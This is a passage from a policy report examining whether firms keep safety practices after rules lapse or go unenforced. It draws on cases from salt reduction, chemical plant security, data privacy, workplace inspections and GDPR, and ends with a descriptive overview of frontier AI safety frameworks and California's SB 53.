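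The improvement then more or less stopped. In *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets*, Bandy, Hollowell and colleagues (2022) found that the average salt content of packaged food fell from 1.04 grams per 100 grams in 2015 to 0.99 in 2020, a change that could be due to chance. They also report that average salt intake was 8.4 grams a day in 2018–19, not significantly different from 2014 and well above the recommended maximum of 6.

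When supervision weakens, progress is likely to suffer first, because further improvements cost money even when keeping past ones costs almost nothing. Each further cut in salt, for example, requires more product development and creates a new risk that customers will switch to a saltier brand. Similarly, the Black share of the workforce at former federal contractors in the United States kept growing after the duty ended, but at about half the rate.

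A stall can do harm even if nothing gets worse. If men's daily intake fell by 0.09 grams less each year than it otherwise would have, the gap after seven years is about 0.6 grams a day. Laverty and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018. The retention share would not show any of this harm, because it compares levels and the level never went back up.

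These estimates assume that salt intake would have kept falling at its old pace. Alun Hughes of University College London, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, called this plausible but "impossible to verify". The easiest cuts probably came first. Tom Sanders of King's College London noted in the same piece that many people find unsalted food unpalatable, and doubted the size of the health effects. The later trend is based only on surveys up to 2014, and the evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Progress might have slowed under supervision too, though perhaps not as soon.

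The industry gives a more favourable account of recent years. FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports figures from the manufacturers' trade body on how much branded products contribute to the salt sold in British grocery shops. That contribution also falls when shoppers buy fewer branded products, even if the recipes stay the same. Bandy and colleagues separated the effect of recipe changes from that of lower sales for 2015 to 2020, and attributed 37% of a much smaller fall in salt sold to lower sales.

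Urine surveys avoid this problem because they measure what people actually eat, but they are infrequent. The UK government's *Report England Sodium Survey 2018 to 2019* describes the last one in England, which used samples from 596 adults. In *Food: Salt*, health minister Baroness Merron (2026) told Parliament that the next would start in late 2026, with results in 2029, 18 years after the supervised targets ended.

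## Whether outsiders can tell that a practice has stopped

Customers, insurers and lenders can punish a firm for dropping a practice only if they find out. In the decision rule above, this pressure raises B by the loss the firm would suffer if they found out, multiplied by the chance that they do. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 60 a year and saves it 20, and customers worth 100 a year would leave if they learned that it had ended. While the firm has to publish inspection results, the chance that they find out is 80%, so B is 20 + 80 = 100 and the firm keeps the precaution. If the duty to publish also ends and the chance falls to 10%, B drops to 30 and the firm stops, even though the same customers would still leave if they knew.

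Researchers need the same information. They know what happened to British audits and Japanese cattle tests because records continued after the requirements ended. When the records end with the rule, researchers may be unable to tell later what firms did.

### What the chemical security rule required

Senator Rand Paul predicted that nobody would notice when the US anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants expired. The Department of Homeland Security introduced the standards in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people's homes. In 2023 about 45,000 US sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts they held. These figures come from *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability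 Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access to restricted areas, background checks, computer security and incident reporting. CISA approved each plan but did not prescribe particular equipment. Its inspectors were supposed to return every two years to check that the site was following the plan.

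The CFATS programme needed periodic renewal by Congress. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate did not take up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The legal authority ended on 28 July. CISA cancelled its inspections and told companies that it could no longer make them follow their plans or report their chemicals, but encouraged them to keep their security measures.

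### What inspectors had found

Sites often fell short of their plans while the rule applied. *State of Chemical Security* (Murray, 2024), a presentation by the CISA official in charge of the programme, counted 14,105 inspections between 2008 and 2023. About 35% of inspections found at least one problem that the site had to fix. CISA officials gave GAO examples such as alarm systems that nobody monitored, poorly controlled chemicals with the wrong labels, and missing background checks.

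When inspectors began checking whether sites were carrying out their approved plans, they found that 34 of the first 69 sites had missed the deadline for at least one measure they had promised, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes a site where inspectors found no chain-link fence and no alarm on the gate of the cage where it kept its chemicals, though its approved plan included both.

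Officials carried out 3,553 of these compliance inspections between the 2014 fiscal year and May 2018, and ordered only two sites to correct departures from their plans. Four other sites paid penalties totaling about $39,000, mostly for failing to submit an acceptable plan. Officials told GAO that they issued few orders because inspectors helped sites fix problems.

Fines this small can't have been the main reason that large chemical companies kept up their security, which gives some support to the view that practices persist. But a company may also repair an alarm because an inspector has asked it to and will be back in two years, and those visits ended on the same day as the fines.

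### What happened after the lapse

Nobody knows how many of the 3,200 sites kept their security measures. By June 2026, almost three years after the lapse, CISA had not assessed the effects, although its officials told GAO they believed security measures had been lost. GAO also asked for CISA's old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form GAO could readily review, and GAO judged them too unreliable to use.

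Without the old data, a researcher who visited every site tomorrow could measure the "after" level in the retention share, but would struggle to find out what the same sites were doing in 2023. The original effect of the rule is also uncertain. HSToday, a homeland security news site, carried the claim that the programme improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average. An industry survey described later gives what seems to be the same figure, but as a 60% increase in the number of security measures. That is a different claim, since ten new cameras may add less security than one guard. In 2018 GAO found that DHS compared a site's measures when the site first submitted a plan with its measures when officials approved the final version. DHS did not measure how much less vulnerable the site had become.

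CISA published an estimate of the problems it was missing. Murray calculated that the agency would have made about 1,650 inspections in the first year after the lapse. If 35% of them had found a problem, about 577 sites, more than one in six of the high-risk sites, might have had an undiscovered weakness.

This estimate assumes that inspectors would have kept finding problems at the same rate as under the rule, so it would be 577 even if no site had dropped a practice. Many of those weaknesses would also have existed with the rule in force, until an inspector found them. If sites relaxed their practices after the rule lapsed, the true number would be higher, but the calculation can't show whether they did.

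Murray's slides also list cuts in security staff, discontinued measures and slower incident reporting among the effects on industry. This suggests some sites had cut back by July 2024, but the slides give no counts, so the number of sites could have been a handful or several hundred.

The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024) reports a January 2024 survey of the trade association's members. The 79 that responded included 62 that had run regulated sites, with 355 such sites between them, about 11% of the total. These 62 companies expected to consider changes to their security measures and spending if the lapse continued, but the published results don't show how many had already made any. The council was campaigning for renewal and 96% of the companies supported it, so they had a reason to stress the danger but none to volunteer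 any drop in security at their own sites.

The survey also came early, in the first six months without the rule, when sites were probably at their most careful. After a 409 to 1 vote in the House, a company could reasonably expect the rule to return within months, and CISA had said it would follow up with sites if it did. By September 2026, after more than three years without the rule, companies had much less reason to keep measures going in case it came back.

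Even a good survey of fences and alarms would need careful interpretation, because some sites still have duties under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2021 GAO compared eight federal chemical security programmes with the now-lapsed standards and found that six had some overlapping requirements.

### Fewer officials to ask

For a while, CISA could still learn about sites that volunteered for an assessment. Bloomberg Government reported at the time of the lapse that the agency had moved its roughly 100 inspectors to ChemLock, a programme that offered free security assessments to any site that asked. These assessments were unlikely to give a fair picture, since a company that had stopped monitoring its alarms had little reason to invite an inspector.

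CISA then lost most of its chemical security staff, going from 214 people at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later, according to GAO. The second figure excludes employees who were on leave and due to depart under the government's resignation schemes. The number of authorised positions fell only from 224 to 207, so most of the jobs still existed but nobody was doing them. CISA stopped most on-site ChemLock assessments and no longer sent inspectors to advise individual sites. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026) quotes a 2026 budget summary that provided for ending ChemLock, though DHS still described it as available in August 2026.

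Representatives of six companies and three trade associations told GAO that site operators no longer knew whom to call. Previously, operators could discuss weaknesses openly with an official who knew their site, without fear of a penalty. The government had learned things from those conversations that no formal report contained. Six companies are too few to represent the industry, but the fall in staff makes their account easy to believe.

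### What the public could see under the rule

Neighbours and customers had never been able to check a site's security. Federal rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), protected security plans and assessments of a site's weaknesses from public disclosure. This secrecy had a good reason, since a published list of broken alarms would help the people the programme was meant to stop, but it also meant a customer in 2022 could not have chosen a supplier by how well it guarded its chemicals.

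Even local emergency services often lacked the information. In 2018 GAO interviewed 15 local planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites, and 13 said they had no access to the programme's data. So when the rule lapsed, the government lost most of its information about these sites, but not much changed for the public, which already had little access to it.

However, ending the federal inspections may have left insurers with evidence they trust less. One company told the American Chemistry Council that it could hire private security inspectors, but that their inspections "do not carry the same weight with insurance companies". This is a single anonymous comment, and it doesn't show how much weight insurers gave the federal inspections. If other insurers take the same view, ending the inspections weakened outside pressure on companies just when that pressure was needed to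 replace the rule. British companies that kept their audits were better placed because they could buy a check that lenders already trusted.

A passer-by can see a security fence, but not whether anyone is watching the cameras behind it. The Congressional Research Service points out that barriers, lights and detectors need trained people to monitor them and respond, and that a company might stop paying for this work. Evidence from other cases suggests that a company would cut these staff before it removed the fence, because they are a running cost and are hard for outsiders to see.

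### Practices that need the government's help

Checks of staff against the terrorist watchlist ended on the day of the lapse, even if companies wanted to continue them. The rule had required high-risk sites to check anyone with unescorted access to restricted areas or critical equipment. A site could send names and dates of birth to CISA, or rely on another federal program that had already vetted the person. CISA began with the sites at greatest risk in December 2015 and extended the checks to the other high-risk sites in 2019.

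The government does not give companies access to the watchlist. A company can still pay for a criminal record or credit check. It can also look at a badge that a federal scheme issued before the lapse, but CISA can't confirm that the badge is valid. In the American Chemistry Council's survey, 75% of companies said the watchlist checks had been important to their sites' security, and 56% said they had no adequate alternative.

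None of the three views in this report covers a case like this well, because they all assume that the firm can continue if it chooses to. Here only the government could supply one part of the practice, so the company's past spending, its staff's habits and its customers' wishes made no difference. In the decision rule, C becomes impossibly high when that part is withdrawn, and the practice stops even if B is large.

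By the government's count, the programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. Murray (2023) wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA was checking about 9,000 names a month just before the lapse. If sites had kept adding people at that pace, about 335,000 would have gained access without a check by September 2026. At one in 38,000, about nine of them would have been on the watchlist. This is a rough guide to the risk, because a person on the watchlist may not be planning an attack, and a company might have turned some of them away for other reasons.

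The checks had cost CISA about $500,000 a year, or very roughly $300,000 for each match. GAO recommended that the agency find a way for companies to use the checks voluntarily and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS refused, citing the legal, privacy and resource problems of collecting personal data without the old framework. It said its existing help, including ChemLock, was enough. GAO disagreed because advice does not give companies access to the list.

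Other practices depended less on the government. Sites had to report security incidents, and CISA used the reports to write advice for the whole industry. A site can still record its own incidents, but it learns less from them if nobody collects reports from the other 3,199 sites. Recording them is then less useful, which may eventually give the site a reason to stop.

States could restore some of the reporting. Six months after the lapse, Chemistry World reported that a Nebraska legislator had proposed a state version of the programme. Most companies in the council's survey opposed state programmes, preferring one federal rule to many different ones.

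### Promises about personal data

Broadband privacy in the United States shows how hard it can be to check a company's promise when there is no rule. In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, adopted privacy rules for internet providers. According to Next TV's *Trump Makes It Official*, the rules would have required providers to get customers' permission before sharing data on their location or the websites and apps they used, and to report data breaches. Congress repealed the rules under the Congressional Review Act, the law it had used against the ergonomics standard, and President Trump signed the repeal on 3 April 2017.

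The law firm Kelley Drye's note *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act* explains that few of the new rules had taken effect when Congress repealed them. Most of these practices had never been required, so the case provides little evidence about whether practices last after a requirement ends. It is more useful for testing whether customers could tell what providers were doing without the rules.

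The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2019 it ordered six internet providers, which together had about 98% of the mobile internet market, to explain how they handled data. FTC staff found that several promised not to sell customers' personal data but let others use it and make money from it, which they disclosed in the fine print of their privacy policies (FTC, 2021). Some also grouped customers by sensitive characteristics such as race and sexual orientation.

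A promise not to sell data can be literally true and still mislead. Suppose a provider works out from browsing records which of its customers are expecting a baby, then charges a pram maker to show them advertisements. The provider has made money from the records without selling them. A customer who read the promise would probably feel reassured and would have no practical way to discover the arrangement.

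The FTC did not show that the repeal made providers behave worse. Its staff had no comparable answers from 2016, so some of these practices may be older than the rules. The FTC also wrote of "several" providers, so others may have kept both the letter and the spirit of their promises. But uncovering these practices took a federal agency with the legal power to demand written answers, and its report appeared four and a half years after the repeal. Meanwhile, customers had been choosing between providers on the basis of the promises.

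The Privacy Shield, an arrangement for US companies that received personal data from the European Union, raises a similar problem. Companies could certify each year to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in July 2020, largely because it thought US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. After that, certification no longer gave companies a legal basis for bringing data to the United States. But the requirement did not disappear completely, because the department kept the scheme running and the Federal Trade Commission could still penalise a company for breaking a promise it had published.

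Anyone could look up which companies renewed their certification. But most companies assessed themselves, so the number of renewals would show only how many still promised to comply. Companies also had a reason to renew that had little to do with privacy, because those still certified when a replacement agreement took effect in July 2023 could move to it without applying again. A high renewal rate could therefore reflect careful handling of data, symbolic compliance or a wish to keep their place in case the arrangement returned. Telling these apart would require examining what companies did with the data before and after the ruling.

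### Can leaks, researchers and whistleblowers fill the gap?

Journalists, researchers and employees sometimes expose a firm that quietly drops a practice, which may make official reporting less important in those cases. The FTC's report, for example, drew on news stories that mobile customers' real-time location data had reached car salesmen, property managers, bail bondsmen and bounty hunters. Because the data had left the company, journalists could learn about the practice from the people who used the data.

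Researchers can also check a practice more easily when the evidence is outside the firm. They can buy a loaf of bread and measure its salt, or visit a website and count the trackers it places in their browser, as they have done to study compliance with EU law. A chemical plant's security staff leave no such evidence. A researcher could ask the company about them, but companies' reports were not very reliable even when the law required them. In 2015 GAO estimated that 44% of the sites at risk of a toxic release had given the government a wrong figure for how far a dangerous cloud could spread.

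Employees know more than outsiders, and the chemical programme gave them a formal way to report violations. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016) reviewed the 105 whistleblower reports that DHS received in the channel's first ten months. Only 8 concerned possible breaches of the chemical security rules, and DHS confirmed 1, at a site that had not registered with the programme as required. Some reports didn't name the site.

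Inspectors found far more. They made 1,052 compliance inspections in the 2016 fiscal year, which overlaps with most of those ten months. At the programme's long-run rate of 35%, about 370 of them would have found a problem. The comparison is rough, because many of those problems were probably too small for an employee to report and the channel was new. Whistleblowers can also reveal what a company hides from inspectors. Still, the gap is so large that whistleblowers seem unlikely to replace routine inspections.

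Whistleblowing has probably become harder since the lapse. An employee who reports that nobody is monitoring an alarm is no longer reporting a breach of these standards, and CISA can't order the company to fix it. The 2014 law that created the reporting channel also banned retaliation against people who used it, and that protection presumably lapsed with the rest of the programme. Employees are also more likely to report a sudden decision, such as dismissing all the guards, than a slow decline as guards leave and the company doesn't replace them.

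An attack or a theft would reveal some of the precautions that had lapsed, but a few years without either reveal almost nothing. Suppose the chance of a serious attack on a US chemical site was 1% a year under the rule and doubled to 2% because many sites dropped their precautions. Three years would pass without an attack about 94% of the time, compared with 97% if every site had kept them.

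## Whether a rule that is no longer enforced still changes behaviour

When the chemical security standards expired, companies' legal duties ended on the same day as the inspections. When a rule is no longer enforced but not repealed, the duties remain. If the law influences companies apart from its penalties, safety practices should last longer in this case than after a repeal.

### Reasons to obey an unenforced rule

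An unenforced rule can still help an injured person win a lawsuit, because American courts often accept a breach as evidence of carelessness, and sometimes as proof of it. This mostly helps customers, visitors and neighbours, since employees generally can't sue their employer.

A future government may also resume enforcement, but the threat depends on how old a violation it can still penalise. OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation, compared with five years in the TikTok case. A factory that ignored a safety rule for three years, then complied just before a stricter administration arrived, would face little risk of being cited for most of that period.

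Many people also want to obey the law, or think a rule describes what a competent professional would do anyway. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, cite a study of nursing homes where nurses stressed professional responsibility and moral standards rather than money. They also cite research which found that environmental regulations themselves had come to influence firms more than the fear of enforcement did. But the researchers credited years of inspection with creating this attitude, and Mendeloff and colleagues wonder whether it would develop if firms did not think resistance was pointless. The attitude might outlast the inspections for a while and then fade as new managers arrive.

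Without inspections, managers may not even know that a rule exists. OSHA has nearly 1,000 standards, and several hundred can apply to a single firm, according to Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*. An inspector who points out a missing guard informs the firm of the rule as well as giving it a reason to worry about penalties. A manager who obeys a rule may also start to feel foolish when rivals ignore it without being penalised.

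### What lasts after an inspector leaves

The years after an inspection are a partial test of these ideas, because the inspector has left and may not return for a long time. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

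The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep fuller logs, which can make it look as though an inspection caused injuries.

The Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the random draw and had to find their own comparison group. That group may have included some workplaces the agency picked but inspectors chose not to visit. Still, injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, so a large bias seems unlikely.

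A federal programme allows a cleaner comparison, because OSHA used a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection and the researchers knew which workplaces were in it. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. In the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, inspected workplaces had only 4% fewer serious injuries over the year of the inspection and the next three, which narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery within the following three years. Inspections appear to reduce serious injuries,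 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

One inspection can evidently have an effect for years, but firms might behave worse if inspections stopped for good. The rules in both studies were still in force, and an employer that had been inspected once could expect to be inspected again. The comparison workplaces also knew that inspectors might come. If that possibility made both groups safer, comparing them would not reveal it, as Levine acknowledged. Yet that part of the effect would disappear if a government announced that it would no longer inspect anyone.

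### Precautions that pay for themselves

Some of the improvement may have lasted because it saved money. Levine testified that an average employer in the California study saved about $6,600 a year in workers' compensation costs.

Watson develops this idea in a model in which an inspector who finds a hazard both fines the plant and makes it fix the problem. In the notation of the decision rule above, with p as the chance of an inspection, a plant takes a precaution in advance if

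B − C ≥ p(B − C − F)

The left side is the plant's net gain from taking the precaution, and the right side is its expected payoff from waiting. Waiting changes nothing unless an inspector comes, in which case the plant has to pay for both the precaution and the fine. If p falls to zero, the condition becomes B ≥ C, so the plant takes only the precautions it believes will pay for themselves.

Managers can misjudge what a precaution is worth. Suppose one costs 100 a year and is worth 120 to the plant, but the manager thinks it is worth 80. She won't adopt it on her own. If an inspector makes her adopt it, she may discover its true value and keep it even if nobody inspects the plant again. If it were actually worth only 60, she would drop it as soon as she stopped expecting inspections.

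Watson compared plants that OSHA had fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5% more people than unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people than unfined plants and were about 70% more likely to close.

Watson's explanation is that low fines tend to go with hazards that are cheap or even profitable to fix. For example, the average fine was $12 per worker for lead violations, which employers can usually fix by having work clothes laundered, and $6,500 for methylene chloride, a solvent that requires expensive air filtration and monitoring.

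The results fit the model, but Watson did not observe what managers believed or whether they kept the precautions. Plants with low fines may also have been better run in ways that the matching did not account for. The claim that plants comply with rules they think are profitable to follow is therefore an interpretation of the data, though it would explain why some improvements outlast an inspection and others do not.

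### Violations that come back

Mendeloff and colleagues looked at whether firms kept complying with particular rules. They took 23,499 inspections of American manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002 that had found a serious violation of at least one of 91 common standards, and checked whether inspections of the same plant over the next ten years found a violation of the same standard.

OSHA's statistics suggest that plants rarely violate the same standard again after being cited. Only 1.5% of the violations it cited in manufacturing between 1992 and 2012 were labelled "repeat", which at the time usually meant a second violation within three years. But inspectors can miss repeat violations, because many inspections cover only part of a plant and a safety specialist is unlikely to notice a breach of a rule on toxic dust. Mendeloff and colleagues therefore focused on planned inspections,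 which tend to cover the whole site, by inspectors with the right training. For the median standard, 7.6% of these inspections found the same violation again. The figure was above 10% for a third of the standards and above 20% for seven.

Dust limits had one of the highest rates, with a new violation in 31% of inspections. The rate for the general rule on machine guards was 36%, but that figure is inflated because violations on different machines both count, such as an unguarded saw in 1995 and an unguarded press in 2001. A narrower rule, on guarding the part of a power press where the worker's hands go, still had a rate of 23%.

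These plants had been caught once and could be fined again, so some practices evidently lapse even under enforcement. The true rates of repeat violation are probably higher than the recorded ones, because inspectors miss some violations. In a 1984 study, inspectors judged that a visit the day before an accident would have revealed a machine-guarding violation more than 80% of the time, but most other kinds only 20 to 50% of the time. If inspectors notice a third of the violations of a rule, a recorded rate of 8% means about 24% of plants were breaking it again.

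The lapses only partly match the pattern among British family doctors, where tasks that needed fresh work declined most. Housekeeping rules, such as keeping floors clean, did have high rates of new violations in most kinds of inspection. Rules that required a written plan had the lowest rates, as one would expect if paperwork lasts longer than practice. But training, which firms have to repeat, lapsed less than most other practices. Machine guards lapsed more, although a guard should cost little to keep once a firm has bought it. Violations that had taken longer to fix also came back more often.

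Guards may often go missing because, unlike fences, they can slow the work, which gives workers a reason to remove them. But missing guards are also unusually easy for inspectors to spot, and Mendeloff and colleagues could not separate what employers did from what inspectors noticed. Their finding that more dangerous violations recurred more often is hard to interpret for the same reason, since inspectors probably look harder for such violations.

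A larger fine for a violation did not make that violation less likely to recur. However, in three of the six kinds of inspection, violations recurred less often when the fines for other violations in the first inspection totaled more than about $20,000. Violations recurred somewhat less often under Presidents Clinton and Obama than under George W. Bush, which might mean that firms responded to the enforcement they expected, but the differences were never statistically significant.

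Time without an inspection seems to matter. Mendeloff and colleagues report that Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010) found that inspectors cite more violations when more time has passed since their last visit. The rate at which a plant broke the same rule again was fairly stable after the first few years, so much of this increase may come from new problems rather than the return of old ones.

### Promises kept under observation

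A government that stops enforcing a rule may hope that firms will regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

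This suggests that surveillance and threats can have different effects. A company that volunteers may want to improve, and regular visits help keep that aim on managers' agendas. A company that volunteers because a regulator has threatened it may want only to make the threat go away. The difference could also arise because the companies that regulators threaten were less willing to improve from the start. Either way, companies tended to keep their promises under conditions that included regular inspection, so the finding gives little support to the hope that self-regulation can replace it.

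### Fewer inspectors in mines and kitchens

A methane explosion killed 29 men at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010. The government had moved its specialist mines inspectorate into the Department of Labour in the late 1990s, and by 2010 two mines inspectors covered the whole country. The Royal Commission on the disaster reported in 2012 that methane had reached explosive levels 21 times in the mine's last 48 days. It found that the department should have stopped the mine from operating, but had assumed the company was obeying the law despite ample evidence that it was not.

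The commission could base those findings on records and testimony, but it had to infer what ignited the gas because investigators could not examine that part of the mine. The claim that closer inspection would have saved the men is also an inference, though a persuasive one, since an inspector who had seen the gas readings would have had strong grounds for closing the mine.

The Pike River mine in New Zealand is weak evidence that firms drop precautions when inspectors withdraw. The company developed the mine after the inspectorate had shrunk, so it had no earlier record of good practice under close inspection. New Zealand had also replaced its detailed mining rules with more general duties in the 1990s, so it is difficult to separate the effect of fewer inspectors from that of looser law. The case does show that a legal duty may achieve little when a company is short of money and nobody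 with the power to stop it is checking its work.

British food inspections look like a better test, because in 2020 councils postponed most routine visits to kitchens they had inspected for years. But hygiene ratings are hard to use as a measure of the result. While visits were on hold, a café rated 5 kept that rating however dirty its kitchen became. When visits resumed, the Food Standards Agency asked councils to start with new businesses and those that posed the greatest risk.

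That order of work could make standards appear to fall when they had not. Suppose 10% of low-risk kitchens and 40% of high-risk ones would fail an inspection in any year. If four fifths of a council's visits are normally to low-risk kitchens, 16% of its inspections end in failure. If it switches to making four fifths of its visits to high-risk kitchens, 34% do, although no kitchen has changed. A fair test would compare each kitchen with its own previous result, and check whether those that had waited longest had declined most. Even then, owners knew that the inspectors were coming back, so the pause is better evidence about the effects of delaying enforcement than about those of ending it.

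### Website trackers after 2018

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows what can happen when regulators don't impose the large penalties a law allows. Legislators passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how organisations may use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

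Most websites load software from outside companies, or vendors, to show advertisements, count visitors or play videos. Many of these vendors can follow a person from site to site. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) covers more than 27,000 popular websites, each visited 14 times between May and December 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect and 12.4 a week afterwards. Most of this 15% drop came within the first few days, and by the end of the year the number was back to its old level. The number of advertising vendors, which had attracted the most attention from regulators, fell by 24% at first and was still 6% below its starting level in December, so about a quarter of that cut remained.

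Weak enforcement may explain the recovery. Regulators issued few fines of any kind in 2018, and none over websites' use of tracking until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey by the central EU privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical means. Websites may have cut back on tracking while they were unsure how strictly the rules would be enforced, then increased it again when they saw no fines for it.

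Websites' first cuts also suggest that they were concerned about penalties. Sites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Two companies with worldwide revenue of €1 billion each risk a fine of up to €40 million, even if one earns €50 million of its revenue in Europe and the other €900 million. The first company has far less European business to lose by being cautious. If the companies had mainly wanted to protect Europeans' privacy, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern.

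Still, only a third of the links between sites and vendors that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year. Most of the recovery came from sites adding vendors they had not used before. The use of outside vendors had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues calculate that growth at the earlier pace would explain about a fifth of the recovery. They had no good comparison group, because many websites outside Europe also had to follow the law, so they trust the immediate drop more than the later rise.

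Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, did use a comparison group and reached a different conclusion about how long the effect lasted. They followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking increased in both groups, but it increased less at publishers the law covered. Those publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 15% fewer, than they would otherwise have had.

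Both results can be true. Suppose websites used 20 trackers before the law and would have used 27 without it, but actually used 23. The law seems to have achieved nothing if 23 is compared with the starting level, but it prevented four trackers per site. Some publishers in the comparison group may also have cut back because of the law, in which case its true effect was larger than estimated. So a law with almost no fines in this industry seems to have restrained websites for at least a year and a half. However, large fines remained possible throughout, and companies might have behaved differently if regulators had publicly ruled them out.

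Some of the compliance was also symbolic. The share of sites using a standard tool to display a privacy notice or ask for consent rose from 9.5% to 17.1% during 2018. But studies cited by Johnson and colleagues found that most sites asking for consent made it harder to refuse than to accept. The studies also found that sites contacted outside vendors before visitors had answered, and visitors could not see the data leaving their browsers.

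Websites cut vendors again when enforcement became more likely. Johnson and colleagues found that the number of vendors fell around two later events, the advertising industry's introduction of a revised consent system in autumn 2020 and a deadline that the French regulator set for spring 2021. Other things were changing too, but the timing suggests that many websites could have managed with fewer vendors all along and did so mainly when they expected someone to check.

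## The rules behind frontier AI safety frameworks and how they could be lifted

In most of the earlier cases, firms adopted a practice because a law required it or a scheme paid for it. Several frontier AI developers, however, published safety frameworks before any law required one, and the American laws that followed mostly require companies to follow the frameworks they have written. If those laws were lifted, what would be at risk therefore depends on which parts of the frameworks the laws added.

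### What a framework contains

A framework usually starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for these abilities. A model that reaches a threshold must have the safeguards set out in the framework, such as filters that block certain requests or limits on who can use the model.

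Frameworks also cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so safeguards on the public version are of little use if the weights are easy to steal.

Another part covers outside review, in which a separate organisation tests the model or checks the developer's conclusions. Frameworks also cover how staff should report and respond to incidents. The most demanding part is usually a promise not to release a model, or not to continue training it, until the safeguards are ready.

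### Voluntary frameworks came first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. There was no penalty for companies that didn't.

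California's legislature acknowledged this history when it passed SB 53, the first American law on the subject. According to the text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate bill that amended the state's RAISE Act contains nearly the same finding.

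The frameworks may not have been entirely voluntary, though. The EU was negotiating its AI Act when Anthropic published its policy, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Companies that wrote frameworks in 2024 could see that a law might be coming. Some AI developers may have been preparing for one, much as Washington's employers took ergonomic precautions in 2001, before anyone could fine them.

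### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

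These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, and risks from models used only internally. A developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

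Some information goes only to the government. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

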